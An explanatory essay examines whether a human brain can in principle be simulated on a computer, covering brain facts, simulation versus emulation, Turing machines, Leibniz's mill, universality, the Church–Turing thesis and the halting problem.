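# Whether a human brain can in principle be simulated on a computer, and what that claim assumes

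## The claim and the terms it uses

The human brain is a physical object, and computers routinely simulate physical objects such as storms, bridges and single nerve cells. Many scientists and philosophers hold that a computer with the right program, the right starting data and enough time and memory could reproduce the activity of a human brain to any chosen degree of accuracy. Nobody has done this, but the claim is about what the laws of nature allow, whether or not anyone does it soon.

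In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, the physicist David Deutsch wrote that a general-purpose computer can emulate "in arbitrarily fine detail" anything the laws of physics require objects to do, given the right program and enough time and memory. Deutsch had earlier proposed a stronger principle, which appears in Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015), that a universal computing machine can "perfectly" simulate every finitely realizable physical system. The difference between perfect simulation and arbitrarily fine detail may matter for the brain, whose voltages vary continuously. Neither version mentions brains, but both cover the brain because it is a physical object.

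Even Searle (2002), a philosopher best known for denying that running a program could ever amount to understanding, thinks a computer can simulate the brain's operations, and he considers the point trivial. A claim that its natural opponents accept so readily is usually weaker than it sounds. How strong this one is depends largely on what "in principle" means and what counts as simulating a brain.

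### What is in a brain

An adult human brain weighs about 1.3 to 1.4 kilograms. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual count of 86 billion neurons, the cells that do most of the signalling. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, reports about 84 billion other cells, most of them glia, which surround and support the neurons.

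The figure of 86 billion neurons is less reliable than people usually assume. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71, and calculated that so small a sample supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second team used the same counting method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84, and its data suggest an average between 61 and 73 billion. The two ranges meet only at about 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

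Neurons signal mainly by spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond that run along a cell's output fibre. Where the fibre meets another cell, at a synapse, the spike usually releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the whole brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. Recordings from patients typically show neurons spiking 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest, with some cortical cells reaching 10 to 20 or more during a task. Slower chemical signals act alongside the spikes. Neuromodulators such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond, and hormones arrive from the rest of the body. Synapses also strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with experience.

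### States, rules and two kinds of copy

To simulate a system, a programmer needs its state, which is the full list of its values at one moment, and an update rule, which determines how those values change by the next moment. For example, the state of a toy neuron could be a single number, *v*, for the voltage it has built up. At each step, the rule multiplies *v* by 0.9, because charge leaks away, and adds any input that has arrived. If the result reaches 1, the neuron spikes and *v* returns to 0. With a steady input of 0.3, *v* goes from 0 to 0.3, 0.57, 0.81 and then past 1, so the neuron spikes every fourth step. A computer that repeats this arithmetic simulates the toy neuron. Simulating a brain would follow the same procedure, though the list might run to trillions of numbers and the rule would be much more complicated.

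Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, put this in general form. A system has a state *x*, receives inputs *I* and produces outputs *O*, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

Here *f* is the update rule and *g* picks out the part of the state that is visible from outside. A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its update rule is also the same, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A program that stored the toy neuron's *v* in different units would still emulate it. A program that looked up each output in an enormous table of possible input histories would reproduce every spike without emulating the neuron, because nothing in the program leaks or builds up as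 *v* does.

In wider use, "simulation" covers any computation that updates a description of a system step by step, using rules meant to match how the system changes. Emulation is a more demanding kind of simulation that also matches the system's internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the writer's brain. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would draw on the memory trace or report that there was none.

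Sandberg and Bostrom ask that an emulation keep all the "relevant properties" of the original, and they concede that deciding which internal properties are relevant is a crucial issue. Programs that emulate old computers reproduce the bits in memory and what the processor does to them, but not the currents in the circuits. Nobody yet has an equivalent list of what to reproduce for a brain. An emulation also need not match the original forever. Noise or chaos may make the two diverge, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept this if the emulation stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same disturbances.

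On this view, a programmer can copy a brain without knowing how it works as a whole. The programmer needs low-level data and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. If rhythmic activity across the cortex turned out to bind separate features into a single concept, for example, a correct simulation of the neurons would produce the rhythm whether or not anyone understood its purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that some understanding is still necessary in practice, if only to know which data to collect.

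### The computer in the claim

"Computer" also has an exact meaning here, which goes back to the idealised device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the device has an endless tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. At each step it reads one square. It then follows a finite table of rules, which uses the symbol and the current state to determine what to write there, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, a machine needs only two rules to write 0 and 1 alternately for ever on a tape of 0s. In state one, it writes 0, moves right and enters state two; in state two, it writes 1, moves right and enters state one.

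A function is Turing-computable if some Turing machine could work it out, however long it took. For a number such as π, whose digits never end, the machine must produce as many digits as anyone asks for. A Turing machine has its own state and update rule, so the question about brains becomes whether a finite table of rules could turn a description of a brain at one moment into a good enough description of it at the next.

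*Computation and the Brain* says that in so far as a mathematical function captures the brain's inputs and outputs, a Turing machine can mimic the brain "in that very abstract sense". This conclusion needs a further argument that the brain's function is Turing-computable, because Turing proved that some well-defined functions are not.

### Four senses of "in principle"

In its weakest sense, "possible in principle" means only that an idea involves no contradiction. Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, in their survey of how philosophers think we know what is possible, give the standard definition of logical possibility as consistency with the laws of logic. A simulated brain is logically possible, but this establishes very little, because a perpetual-motion machine is also logically possible even though the laws of physics rule it out.

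More often the phrase means that a computer with unlimited memory and time could do the task. Deutsch uses it this way, as the proviso about time and memory shows, and theorists mean the same thing when they call a problem computable. How much computation a problem needs is a separate question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) uses to sort problems already known to be computable.

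A stricter reading requires a computer that could exist in our universe, which has a finite amount of matter. Some Turing-computable functions fail this requirement because computing them might take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. The practical reading is the strictest, as it requires that people could build the computer and load it with the right program and accurate data from a brain.

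One can accept that an unlimited computer could simulate a brain and consistently deny that any real computer could. For instance, someone might think that only an atom-by-atom model would be faithful and that no machine made of atoms could run it in a reasonable time. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for this position. They base brain emulation on the idea that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system computes, but add that this idea, even if true, does not guarantee that the computation is feasible.

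Someone can also believe that a suitable computer could exist but doubt that anyone will ever fill it with the right data. The present state of the field gives that doubt some support. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. So hardware can already simulate roughly as many neurons as a human brain has, if the neurons are crude. But the wiring came from brain imaging far too coarse to show a synapse. No synapse-level map of a human brain exists, and the largest piece imaged in such detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues accordingly class human-scale runs as feasibility studies.

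### What the simulation would have to achieve

The meaning of "simulating a brain" varies just as much. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish nine levels of success, the first three of which are steps toward emulation but do not yet count as emulations.

| Level | Name | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
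| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list joined, with an entry for each component |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Activity of the kind brains produce, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of typical human behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to that of one particular brain than any other brain's would be |
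| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being the original person, or a genuine continuation of that person |

A computer whose simulated neurons drift in and out of something like sleep would reach level 3 but might be incapable of conversation. Reproducing human behaviour in general is much harder, and reproducing a particular person's behaviour is a separate goal that requires different data. A model of a typical human brain can fill gaps in its data with averages, but a model of one person's brain has less freedom to do so, since averages remove what sets that person apart. At level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom expect the copy to keep most of the original's memories and skills. If the original was an animal, people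 who knew it should be able to recognise the copy.

Searle disagrees with the optimists about consciousness. In his example, a person who knows no Chinese could carry out every step of a program for understanding Chinese and still not understand a word. He can therefore accept that a computer could simulate the brain's operations while denying that the result would have a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set aside levels 6a to 6c, which they consider poorly understood and hard to test. They suggest that a sufficiently detailed emulation would reach some or all of the higher levels if mental facts depend wholly on physical ones, but whether they do is disputed.

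### The assumptions of the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom also set out what their project takes for granted. Slightly reworded, the list runs as follows.

- Physicalism: everything, minds included, depends on the physical, so that there is no mental difference without a physical one.
- Multiple realizability: the same mental state can occur in different physical materials.
- Computability: brain activity is Turing-computable, or any uncomputable part of it has no functionally relevant effect on behaviour.
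- No need for whole-system understanding (their term is "non-organicism"): knowledge of the parts and their interactions is enough.
- Scale separation: at some level between atoms and the whole brain, a model can leave out finer detail and still get the larger behaviour right.
- Component tractability: researchers can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them accurately.
- Simulation tractability: a computer that people could realistically build can run the resulting model.
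- Brain-centredness: accurate behaviour requires a simulation of the brain and some parts of the body, but not of the entire body.

Some versions of the claim need only some of these assumptions. Sandberg and Bostrom call physicalism convenient but not strictly necessary, and they assume multiple realizability only for level 6b, the conscious mind. Scale separation may be indispensable for a computer that has to fit inside the universe. A computer with unlimited memory could do without it by following every particle in the brain, which they think would plausibly be enough.

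## Why a computer can imitate a windmill and a windmill cannot imitate a computer

A sceptic can distrust all of these assumptions because people have always compared the brain with the newest machine of their day. Searle made this point in *Minds, Brains and Science* (quoted in O'Reilly's *Architecture and Design*, a chapter of a book on software). When he was a child, people assured him that the brain was a telephone switchboard ("What else could it be?"). The neuroscientist Charles Sherrington had compared it to a telegraph system, Freud to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, and Leibniz to a mill. Searle had also heard that some ancient Greeks compared it to a catapult. The digital computer is the latest of these comparisons, and later generations may find it just as quaint.

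Historians can identify why several of these comparisons failed. Cobb (2021) reports in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* that Descartes suggested in the 1630s that the brain worked hydraulically, like the moving statues in Parisian parks, but researchers who cut through nerves found no such fluid. In the nineteenth century the favourite comparison was the telegraph. By 1894 the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal was objecting that a telegraph network is a fixed grid, whereas the brain changes as it develops and learns. A telephone exchange is more flexible because it can reroute messages, but it lacks even simple feedback loops. Some researchers now prefer the internet, but its designers meant it to keep working when key parts fail, whereas damage to particular areas of a brain can be decisive.

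The large language model is the newest candidate metaphor for the mind. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, warns that people who encounter fluent chatbots may start to believe that human thought works the same way, and compares this belief to earlier hydraulic, mechanical and computational metaphors. Capraro has no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is. The inference behind it is invalid because two systems can produce similar language by different processes.

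This record is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that every such comparison fails. The comparison of the heart with a pump was right, and even the comparison of nerves with telegraph wires was useful for a time. The physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz pointed out in 1863 that the same kind of wire can ring a bell or explode a mine, depending on the apparatus at its end. He argued that nerves likewise all carry one kind of signal, which the brain interprets in different ways. Marcus (2015) concedes the poor record in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* but still defends the computer comparison. The case for simulation also has a defence that does not depend on any resemblance between brains and computers.

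### Leibniz's mill

Leibniz does not really belong on Searle's list. In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, he asked readers to imagine a machine built so that it could think, feel and perceive, and then to imagine it enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts that work upon one another" and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine. The translation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* has "windmill" where others have "mill".

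In this passage, Leibniz supposes a thinking machine only for the sake of argument, and he mentions the mill to give the reader an idea of its size. He doesn't suggest that a mill could think. Elsewhere he rejects the comparison, writing that a thinking being "is not a mechanical thing like a watch or a mill" (quoted in Lodge 2014, *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*).

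In Lodge's reconstruction, the argument starts from the premise that size, shape and motion cannot explain perception or thought. Leibniz adds a principle he had held since at least 1669, that a body has only properties whose cause can be derived from its essence. If matter has only size, shape and motion, it follows that matter does not perceive. The mill helps the reader see how little a mechanical explanation can draw on, but it adds no premise to the argument. Leibniz sometimes used clocks and watches for the same purpose.

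The premise is the weak point, because a visitor who sees no explanation may have failed to find it. Leibniz recognized this in a 1702 reply to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, where he wrote that being unable to conceive of something does not prove it impossible unless one can show where it conflicts with reason. Scholars disagree about what conflict he had in mind. Margaret Wilson thought it was between the unity of a conscious perceiver and the divisibility of any machine, but Lodge finds no textual evidence that Leibniz meant that kind of unity. Stewart Duncan thinks Leibniz was mainly appealing to the intuition that no mechanical account could ever explain perception.

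Whichever reading is right, the argument applies to brains as well as computers, because a visitor to an enlarged brain would also find only parts acting on other parts. If the argument works, it works against the view that brains think by mechanical means. It does not rule out simulation, since a visitor who wrote down the position of every part, and how each part pushed the next, would have a state and an update rule. Cobb connects the mill with a remark that the psychologist Stuart Sutherland made in 1974. Sutherland imagined scientists who had a complete wiring diagram of someone's brain and everything else they needed to build an exact simulation. He argued that they still could not claim to understand the brain, because "we would merely have succeeded in simulating its workings". His argument is compatible with the claim that simulating a brain is possible.

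### One machine in place of many

The reply to the sceptic comes from universality, which lets one computer do the work of many different machines. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* points out that when Turing described the idea in 1936, engineers still thought of building different machines for different purposes.

Turing later gave a small example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A wheel with three positions clicks round to the next one every second unless someone holds it still with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in position 3. A short table describes the machine completely. With the lever off, position 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3 and 3 leads back to 1; with the lever on, each position leads to itself. A computer that stores the table and the current position can look up the next position every second and report whether the lamp is lit. A programmer can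 make the same computer imitate a turnstile or a set of traffic lights by replacing the table.

Turing called any device that jumps between clearly separate states a "discrete-state machine". A digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic every such machine, given a new program for each one.

The wheel cannot imitate the computer because it has too few states. It has three, while Turing put the number for the computer then working at Manchester at about 2 to the power of 165,000. He measured a machine's storage capacity by the base-2 logarithm of its number of states, which gives about 1.6 bits for the wheel and 165,000 bits, or roughly 20 kilobytes, for the Manchester machine.

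A windmill cannot imitate a computer mainly because it has nowhere to store instructions and no mechanism for carrying them out. The number of states does not fully explain the difference, because a windmill's sails can turn at any speed within a continuous range. A computer holds its instructions in the same store as its data. Some instructions are conditional, such as one that makes the machine jump to a different part of the program if a certain storage position contains 0. Such instructions let the same few parts carry out any procedure that a programmer can spell out. A windmill's sails, shaft and gears fix its rule of behaviour, so changing the rule means altering those parts.

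Wood and gears do not in themselves prevent a windmill from imitating a computer. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he designed in the nineteenth century but never completed, was to store its numbers on wheels and cards, without electricity. Turing cited it to show that the electrical activity of both brains and modern computers is only a superficial similarity. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, points out that people have also built computers that work by fluid flow, or out of marbles or Tinkertoys, a construction toy. Someone could probably build a universal computer from the gears of a few dismantled windmills, but the result would no longer be a windmill.

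### Turing's argument on the radio

Turing applied universality to the brain in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC first broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that a digital computer "will not replace a bulldozer or a steam-engine or a telescope", but that it will replace any rival design of calculating machine, by which he meant any machine that takes in data and later prints results. The programmer only has to make the computer calculate what the other machine would print, and then print it. Turing argued that if the brains of animals and people are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer "will behave like a brain".

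He also drew a stronger conclusion, that a computer imitating a machine that deserved the name "brain" would itself be a brain. This requires the extra premise that a good enough imitation of a brain is a brain, which the claim about simulation does not need. The argument covers only whether the computer would print the same answers, so by itself it supports a claim of simulation but not of emulation.

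Turing said that people could reasonably challenge several of his assumptions. The first was that a brain is more like a calculator than a bulldozer. A bulldozer moves earth, which a computer cannot do by printing output. A brain acts on the body largely through nerve signals, and a computer could send equivalent signals to a motor or a simulated body. The assumption is therefore plausible for behaviour, but much less secure for consciousness, which some philosophers think a simulated brain would lack, just as a simulated windmill grinds no flour.

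Turing's second assumption was that calculation could in principle predict what the brain does, though he admitted that nobody knew how to do it. He mentioned the physicist Arthur Eddington, who had argued that quantum indeterminacy made such a prediction impossible even in theory. Turing did not answer Eddington directly, but later in the talk, while discussing free will, he suggested that a machine's behaviour could depend on something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. A computer with such a random source could not predict which of several things a particular brain would do. It might still produce each of them with the right probability, which would satisfy Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard for an emulation.

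The remaining assumptions concerned storage and speed. Turing thought the computers of 1951 might be fast enough but probably had too little storage, and he guessed that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer. Based on the storage capacity he had published for that computer a year earlier, that would be about 2 megabytes. Storing a single bit for each of 100 trillion synapses, at the low end of current estimates, would take about 12.5 terabytes, or six million times as much.

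If the only aim is to reproduce a brain's activity, speed matters less than storage, because a slow simulation goes through the same states as a fast one but takes longer. Slowness becomes a problem when the simulated brain has to catch a real ball or hold a conversation with a person at normal speed.

Turing considered the program a greater difficulty than the hardware. He explained that imitating a more complicated brain takes a larger computer and a more complicated program, but not a more complicated computer design. He compared the programmer to someone on a desert island trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars, short of paper and, worse, with no idea what to write. Turing agreed that this ignorance was the wisest ground for objecting to the phrase "electronic brain". He was inclined to think that someone would eventually find a suitable program, by a process resembling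 teaching.

### One step of each simulation

A short calculation shows how little a computer's task changes when the subject is a nerve cell and not a windmill. In the windmill simulation, the state is a single number, the speed of the sails, *ω*. The wind delivers power *P*, and dividing this by the speed gives the torque, or turning force, that the wind applies. The millstones resist with a load torque *L*. Whatever torque is left over speeds up the sails, and the inertia *J* determines by how much. Over a short time step Δt,

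new ω = ω + Δt × (P/ω − L) / J.

The neuron's state is again its voltage, *V*, which leaks back towards a resting value while an input *I* pushes it up. The time constant *τ* measures how slowly the cell responds:

new V = V + Δt × (V_rest − V + I) / τ.

| | Windmill | Simple neuron |
|---|---|---|
| State now | 1.5 rad/s, about 14 turns a minute | −70 mV |
| Fixed properties | Inertia 100,000 kg m² | Time constant 20 ms, resting voltage −70 mV |
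| Acting on it | Wind power 19.3 kW, load torque 12,000 N m | Input worth 20 mV |
| Net push | 19,300/1.5 − 12,000 = about 867 N m | −70 − (−70) + 20 = 20 mV |
| Rate of change | 867/100,000 = 0.00867 rad/s per second | 20/20 = 1 mV per millisecond |
| Time step | 0.1 s | 1 ms |
| New state | about 1.5009 rad/s | −69 mV |

The computer then feeds each new state back into its formula. If nothing else changes, the second step takes the sails to about 1.5017 rad/s and the neuron to −68.05 mV. The sails settle at about 1.61 rad/s, where the wind's torque equals the load. The neuron's voltage rises toward −50 mV. If the program makes the cell spike when it reaches −55 mV, the first spike comes at the 28th step.

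Both results are approximations, because the formulas treat the rate of change as constant during each step. The exact solution for the neuron after one millisecond is about −69.025 mV, so the single step is off by 0.025 mV. Two steps of half a millisecond give −69.0125 mV, which roughly halves the error. In a case this simple, a programmer can make the error as small as they like by taking shorter steps.

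A computer simulates a windmill and a neuron by the same method. It calculates a rate of change from the current state, multiplies it by the time step and adds the result to that state. No part of the computer has to rotate to simulate the windmill or leak charge to simulate the neuron.

A windmill can imitate a few things too. If the wind supplied a steady torque and friction rose in proportion to speed, the speed of the sails would follow the same equation as the neuron's voltage. With the same inertia, and friction of 10,000 N m for each radian per second, the time constant would be 10 seconds. An engineer could use the mill to model one neuron, 500 times slower than the real cell, as long as the neuron did not spike. An analog computer works the same way, using one physical quantity to represent another. But a neuron with a different equation would need a different mill, and a network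 would need many connected mills. On a digital computer, either change can be made by editing the program.

### How far the reply reaches

A computer differs from the other machines on the sceptic's list because it is universal and can simulate all of them. Cajal's objection counted against the telegraph because telegraph wires stay where engineers put them. In a simulation, a programmer can add a rule that makes and breaks connections, and can add feedback loops just as easily. If neuroscientists discover that the brain works on some unknown principle, a programmer can add that too, provided it is Turing-computable. The long run of failed comparisons is therefore weak evidence against simulation, because the earlier machines failed for having the wrong structure, and a programmer can change the structure of a simulation to match the brain's.

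The sceptic's history still counts against a different claim, that the brain is organised like a computer or a language model. Universality doesn't support that claim, because a computer can imitate a windmill as well as a neuron, and windmills aren't organised like computers.

Universality also does not show that a computer can simulate the brain. Turing's 1950 account of universality covered discrete-state machines, so it applies to the brain only if the brain can be treated as one, which is a substantial assumption. Turing conceded that strictly speaking no such machines exist, because everything really moves continuously. A light switch passes through positions between on and off, which people can ignore because they only care whether the light is on. Engineers design computers so that the in-between states make no difference. Nobody designed the brain that way, and small differences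 in voltage may affect how it works.

We cannot tell from mathematics alone whether a programmable rule would be accurate enough for a brain. Maley makes a similar point about which physical objects count as computers. We can use number theory to tell whether a number is prime, but not to count the clouds in a photograph, because someone first has to decide where one cloud ends and the next begins. The Church–Turing thesis does not settle the question either, because it concerns what a person could calculate by following fixed rules, and a brain may do other things too.

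## Why the Church–Turing thesis alone does not show that a brain can be simulated

Logicians in the 1930s wanted an exact account of what it means to calculate something by rule. They called a procedure for doing this an "effective method", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions that such a method must meet. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions. It produces the result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes a mistake. A person could carry it out with only paper and pencil. It requires no insight or ingenuity. Long division meets all four conditions. In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proposed what people now call the Church–Turing thesis: if there is an effective method for calculating something, a Turing machine can calculate it.

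At that time a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rote, and thousands of them worked for businesses, governments and researchers. Turing designed his machine as an idealised version of such a person. He wanted to prove that no method a person could follow would decide, for every formula in a standard system of logic, whether it was provable. His proof did not need to cover what other kinds of machine might be able to do.

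The evidence for the thesis is strong. Church, Turing and others defined calculation by rule in very different ways, yet all their definitions turned out to cover the same functions. Turing also argued from the limits of a human calculator, who can recognise only a finite number of symbols, look at only a limited number of squares of paper at once, and needs only a finite number of "states of mind". A finite table can therefore list what the person does next in each state of mind when particular symbols are in view, and a machine that follows the table will do the same calculation. Turing still did not think anyone could prove the thesis in the ordinary way, and described a close relative of it as "something between a theorem and a definition".

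Turing's argument works whatever goes on inside the person's head, because the tables record only what the person writes, where they look and which table they use next. For the same reason, we can't learn much about brains from it. When someone does long division, the thesis covers the marks on the paper but not the neurons that move the hand, which may not follow anything like the rules of division.

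### The quick inference

Searle dealt with simulation in only a few lines of *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He took Church's thesis to mean that a digital computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. So "it follows trivially", he wrote, that a computer can simulate the brain's operations in the same sense that it can simulate the weather, the New York stock market or the pattern of airline flights over Latin America.

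The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar claim in the same year, which they presented as a consequence of Turing's results. They wrote that a standard digital computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time "can compute any rule-governed input–output function" and can therefore display any systematic pattern of responses to its environment (quoted in Piccinini 2007, *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*).

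In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* (1998), the philosopher Jack Copeland used the term "Church–Turing fallacy" for the belief that the Church–Turing thesis, or something Church or Turing proved, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. He found the fallacy, or exaggerated claims close to it, in the work of several well-known writers on the mind. Piccinini traces it to at least 1951, when the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a suitable network of idealised neurons could produce any behaviour that could be described completely and unambiguously in words.

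The Churchlands were more careful in 1983. They wrote that whatever is computable is Turing-computable, and that if what the "mind-brain" does is computable, a computer can in principle simulate it (quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry). This argument is valid, but they assumed "with some safety" that what the mind-brain does is computable, which a sceptic would dispute.

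Searle might reply that he asked only whether a computer could simulate the brain under *some* description. The answer to that question may be trivially yes, because "asleep at night and awake by day" describes a brain, and a timer could simulate that pattern. But for a description detailed enough to reproduce human behaviour, someone would have to show that a Turing machine can carry out each step.

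### A precise question that no Turing machine can always answer

The halting problem shows that defining a problem precisely does not guarantee that a computer can solve it. The problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. A program that counts up from 1 and stops at the first number whose square is more than 50 will stop at 8. A program that counts up from 1 and stops at the first even number whose square is odd will run for ever, because there is no such number.

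If we number all the Turing machines, we can define the halting function *h*(*n*, *m*), which equals 1 if machine *n* eventually stops after starting with the number *m* on its tape, and 0 if it never stops. The definition is precise, since every machine either stops or does not. But we cannot always find the function's value by running machine *n*, because a machine that has not stopped after a billion steps might stop on the next one or go on forever.

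No Turing machine can compute *h* by any cleverer method either. If one could, we could build it into another machine, D, which takes a number *n* and computes *h*(*n*, *n*). If the answer is 1, D loops forever. If the answer is 0, D stops. D is also a Turing machine, so it has a number, *d*. We can then give D its own number. If D stops, then *h*(*d*, *d*) is 1, so D loops forever. If D never stops, then *h*(*d*, *d*) is 0, so D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so the machine that computes *h* cannot exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Martin Davis first formulated the halting problem in the early 1950s, though people usually credit Turing with it.

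The halting function is a counterexample to the Churchlands' 1990 claim. It always gives the same output for the same input, by a rule that fits in one sentence, so it is "rule-governed" in any ordinary sense. A creature whose responses followed it would behave systematically, yet no standard computer could reproduce all its responses. Such functions are not rare. Piccinini points out that we could number all the functions that standard computers can compute, but there are far too many functions in total to number.

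Searle's phrase "a set of steps" has a similar problem. In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing described O-machines, which are Turing machines with at least one extra basic operation. This operation, which he called an oracle, returns the value of some uncomputable function such as *h*. An O-machine follows a finite program one definite step at a time, but as Copeland argues, no ordinary Turing machine can simulate it, because one that did would be able to compute *h*. Searle's version of the thesis would have to be limited to steps that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, and nobody has shown that all the brain's steps are like that.

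Turing did not explain how an oracle would work, and nobody has built one. Theorists have imagined machines that would do the same job, including a Turing machine that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. To compute a value of the halting function, this accelerating machine writes 0 on an answer square and starts simulating the machine being tested. If the simulated machine halts, the accelerating machine changes the 0 to 1. After two moments it has had time for infinitely many steps, so the answer square must be right. It is an example of a hypercomputer, a hypothetical device that computes something no ordinary Turing machine can. Such a machine may well be physically impossible, but that would follow from the laws of physics, not from the Church–Turing thesis.

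None of this is evidence that the brain does anything uncomputable. The halting problem does not prevent one computer from simulating another. A universal machine can simulate any Turing machine step by step, although no program can determine in every case whether that machine will ever stop. Similarly, a computer might accurately simulate a brain second by second, even if no general method could predict whether the brain, given unlimited time, would ever have a particular thought.

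### Two theses about physical systems

To reach a conclusion about brains, we need a thesis about physical systems, not about what a person can calculate with pencil and paper. In *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the traditional thesis as a claim about what we mean by computation, which we become convinced of by thinking harder. The physical version is a claim about what the universe allows people to compute, so future evidence could prove it false.

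Piccinini adds that the thesis has two physical versions that people seldom distinguish. According to the modest physical thesis, every function that a physical computing device can compute is Turing-computable. This is true if and only if hypercomputers are physically impossible. Piccinini considers that an open question, but finds little evidence that people could build and use a hypercomputer. He also sees little reason to think that neurons, which occupy a small region of ordinary space, have access to the exotic physical conditions that hypercomputer designs require.

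The modest physical thesis applies to the brain only if the brain computes, and the thesis cannot establish whether the brain, the weather or the solar system computes. If we learned in some other way that the brain computes, the thesis would imply that the brain is not a hypercomputer.

In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) later made the modest version more exact by adding a usability constraint. A physical process counts as a computation only if a finite observer could use it to obtain the values of a desired function. He argues that none of the proposed counterexamples has yet met this standard. The constraint makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful for brain simulation. Suppose the voltage of a patch of brain tissue depended on the halting function, but in a way too tangled for anyone to use the tissue to obtain the function's values. The tissue would not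 count as a computing device, so the modest thesis could still be true even though a Turing machine might be unable to simulate the tissue.

The bold physical thesis is that whatever any physical system does, computing or not, is Turing-computable. Since the brain is a physical system, the thesis would imply that a brain can in principle be simulated, if it were true. Piccinini argues that it is false as it stands, because no Turing machine can reproduce a genuinely random process. A Turing machine always gives the same output for the same input.

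The bold thesis is hard to state exactly, even for systems without randomness. Physicists mostly describe nature with quantities that vary continuously, whereas a Turing machine works with separate symbols. Some mathematicians have extended computing to include operations on exact real numbers. But a single real number has endless digits, which could store the answer to every halting question. Piccinini points out that these extensions make every function from strings of symbols to strings of symbols computable. Many of those functions are not Turing-computable, so the bold thesis is again false under this broader meaning of "computable".

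Piccinini also argues that the bold thesis would be a poor basis for computationalism, the view that the brain's computations explain mental abilities. The thesis covers thunderstorms as well as brains, so it cannot identify anything special about minds. This is a good objection to using the thesis to argue for computationalism, but it does not affect whether a brain can be simulated, since simulating a brain does not require it to differ from a thunderstorm in this respect.

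### The conditions that Gandy, Deutsch and Wolfram attached

The best-known physical versions of the thesis come with conditions, and it is an open question whether a brain meets all of them. Robin Gandy, a logician who had been Turing's student, was perhaps the first person to separate Turing's thesis from the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can. In 1980 he proved a limited form of the second claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his proof covers discrete, deterministic mechanical devices, including ones with many parts working at once, as long as they satisfy four principles. Among other things, these principles require a lower limit on the size of the parts, an upper limit on the speed of signals and a limit on the number of types of basic part. They also require each change to depend only on the immediate surroundings of the parts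 that change.

A brain seems to satisfy some of these requirements. Its signals travel far below the speed of light, and its cells mostly affect their neighbours. But its voltages vary continuously, and chance may affect some of its molecular events. Gandy explicitly excluded continuous systems, which he called analogue machines, from his proof. Later writers have described deterministic discrete devices that also fall outside his principles, such as a hypothetical computer that uses gravity's slowing of time.

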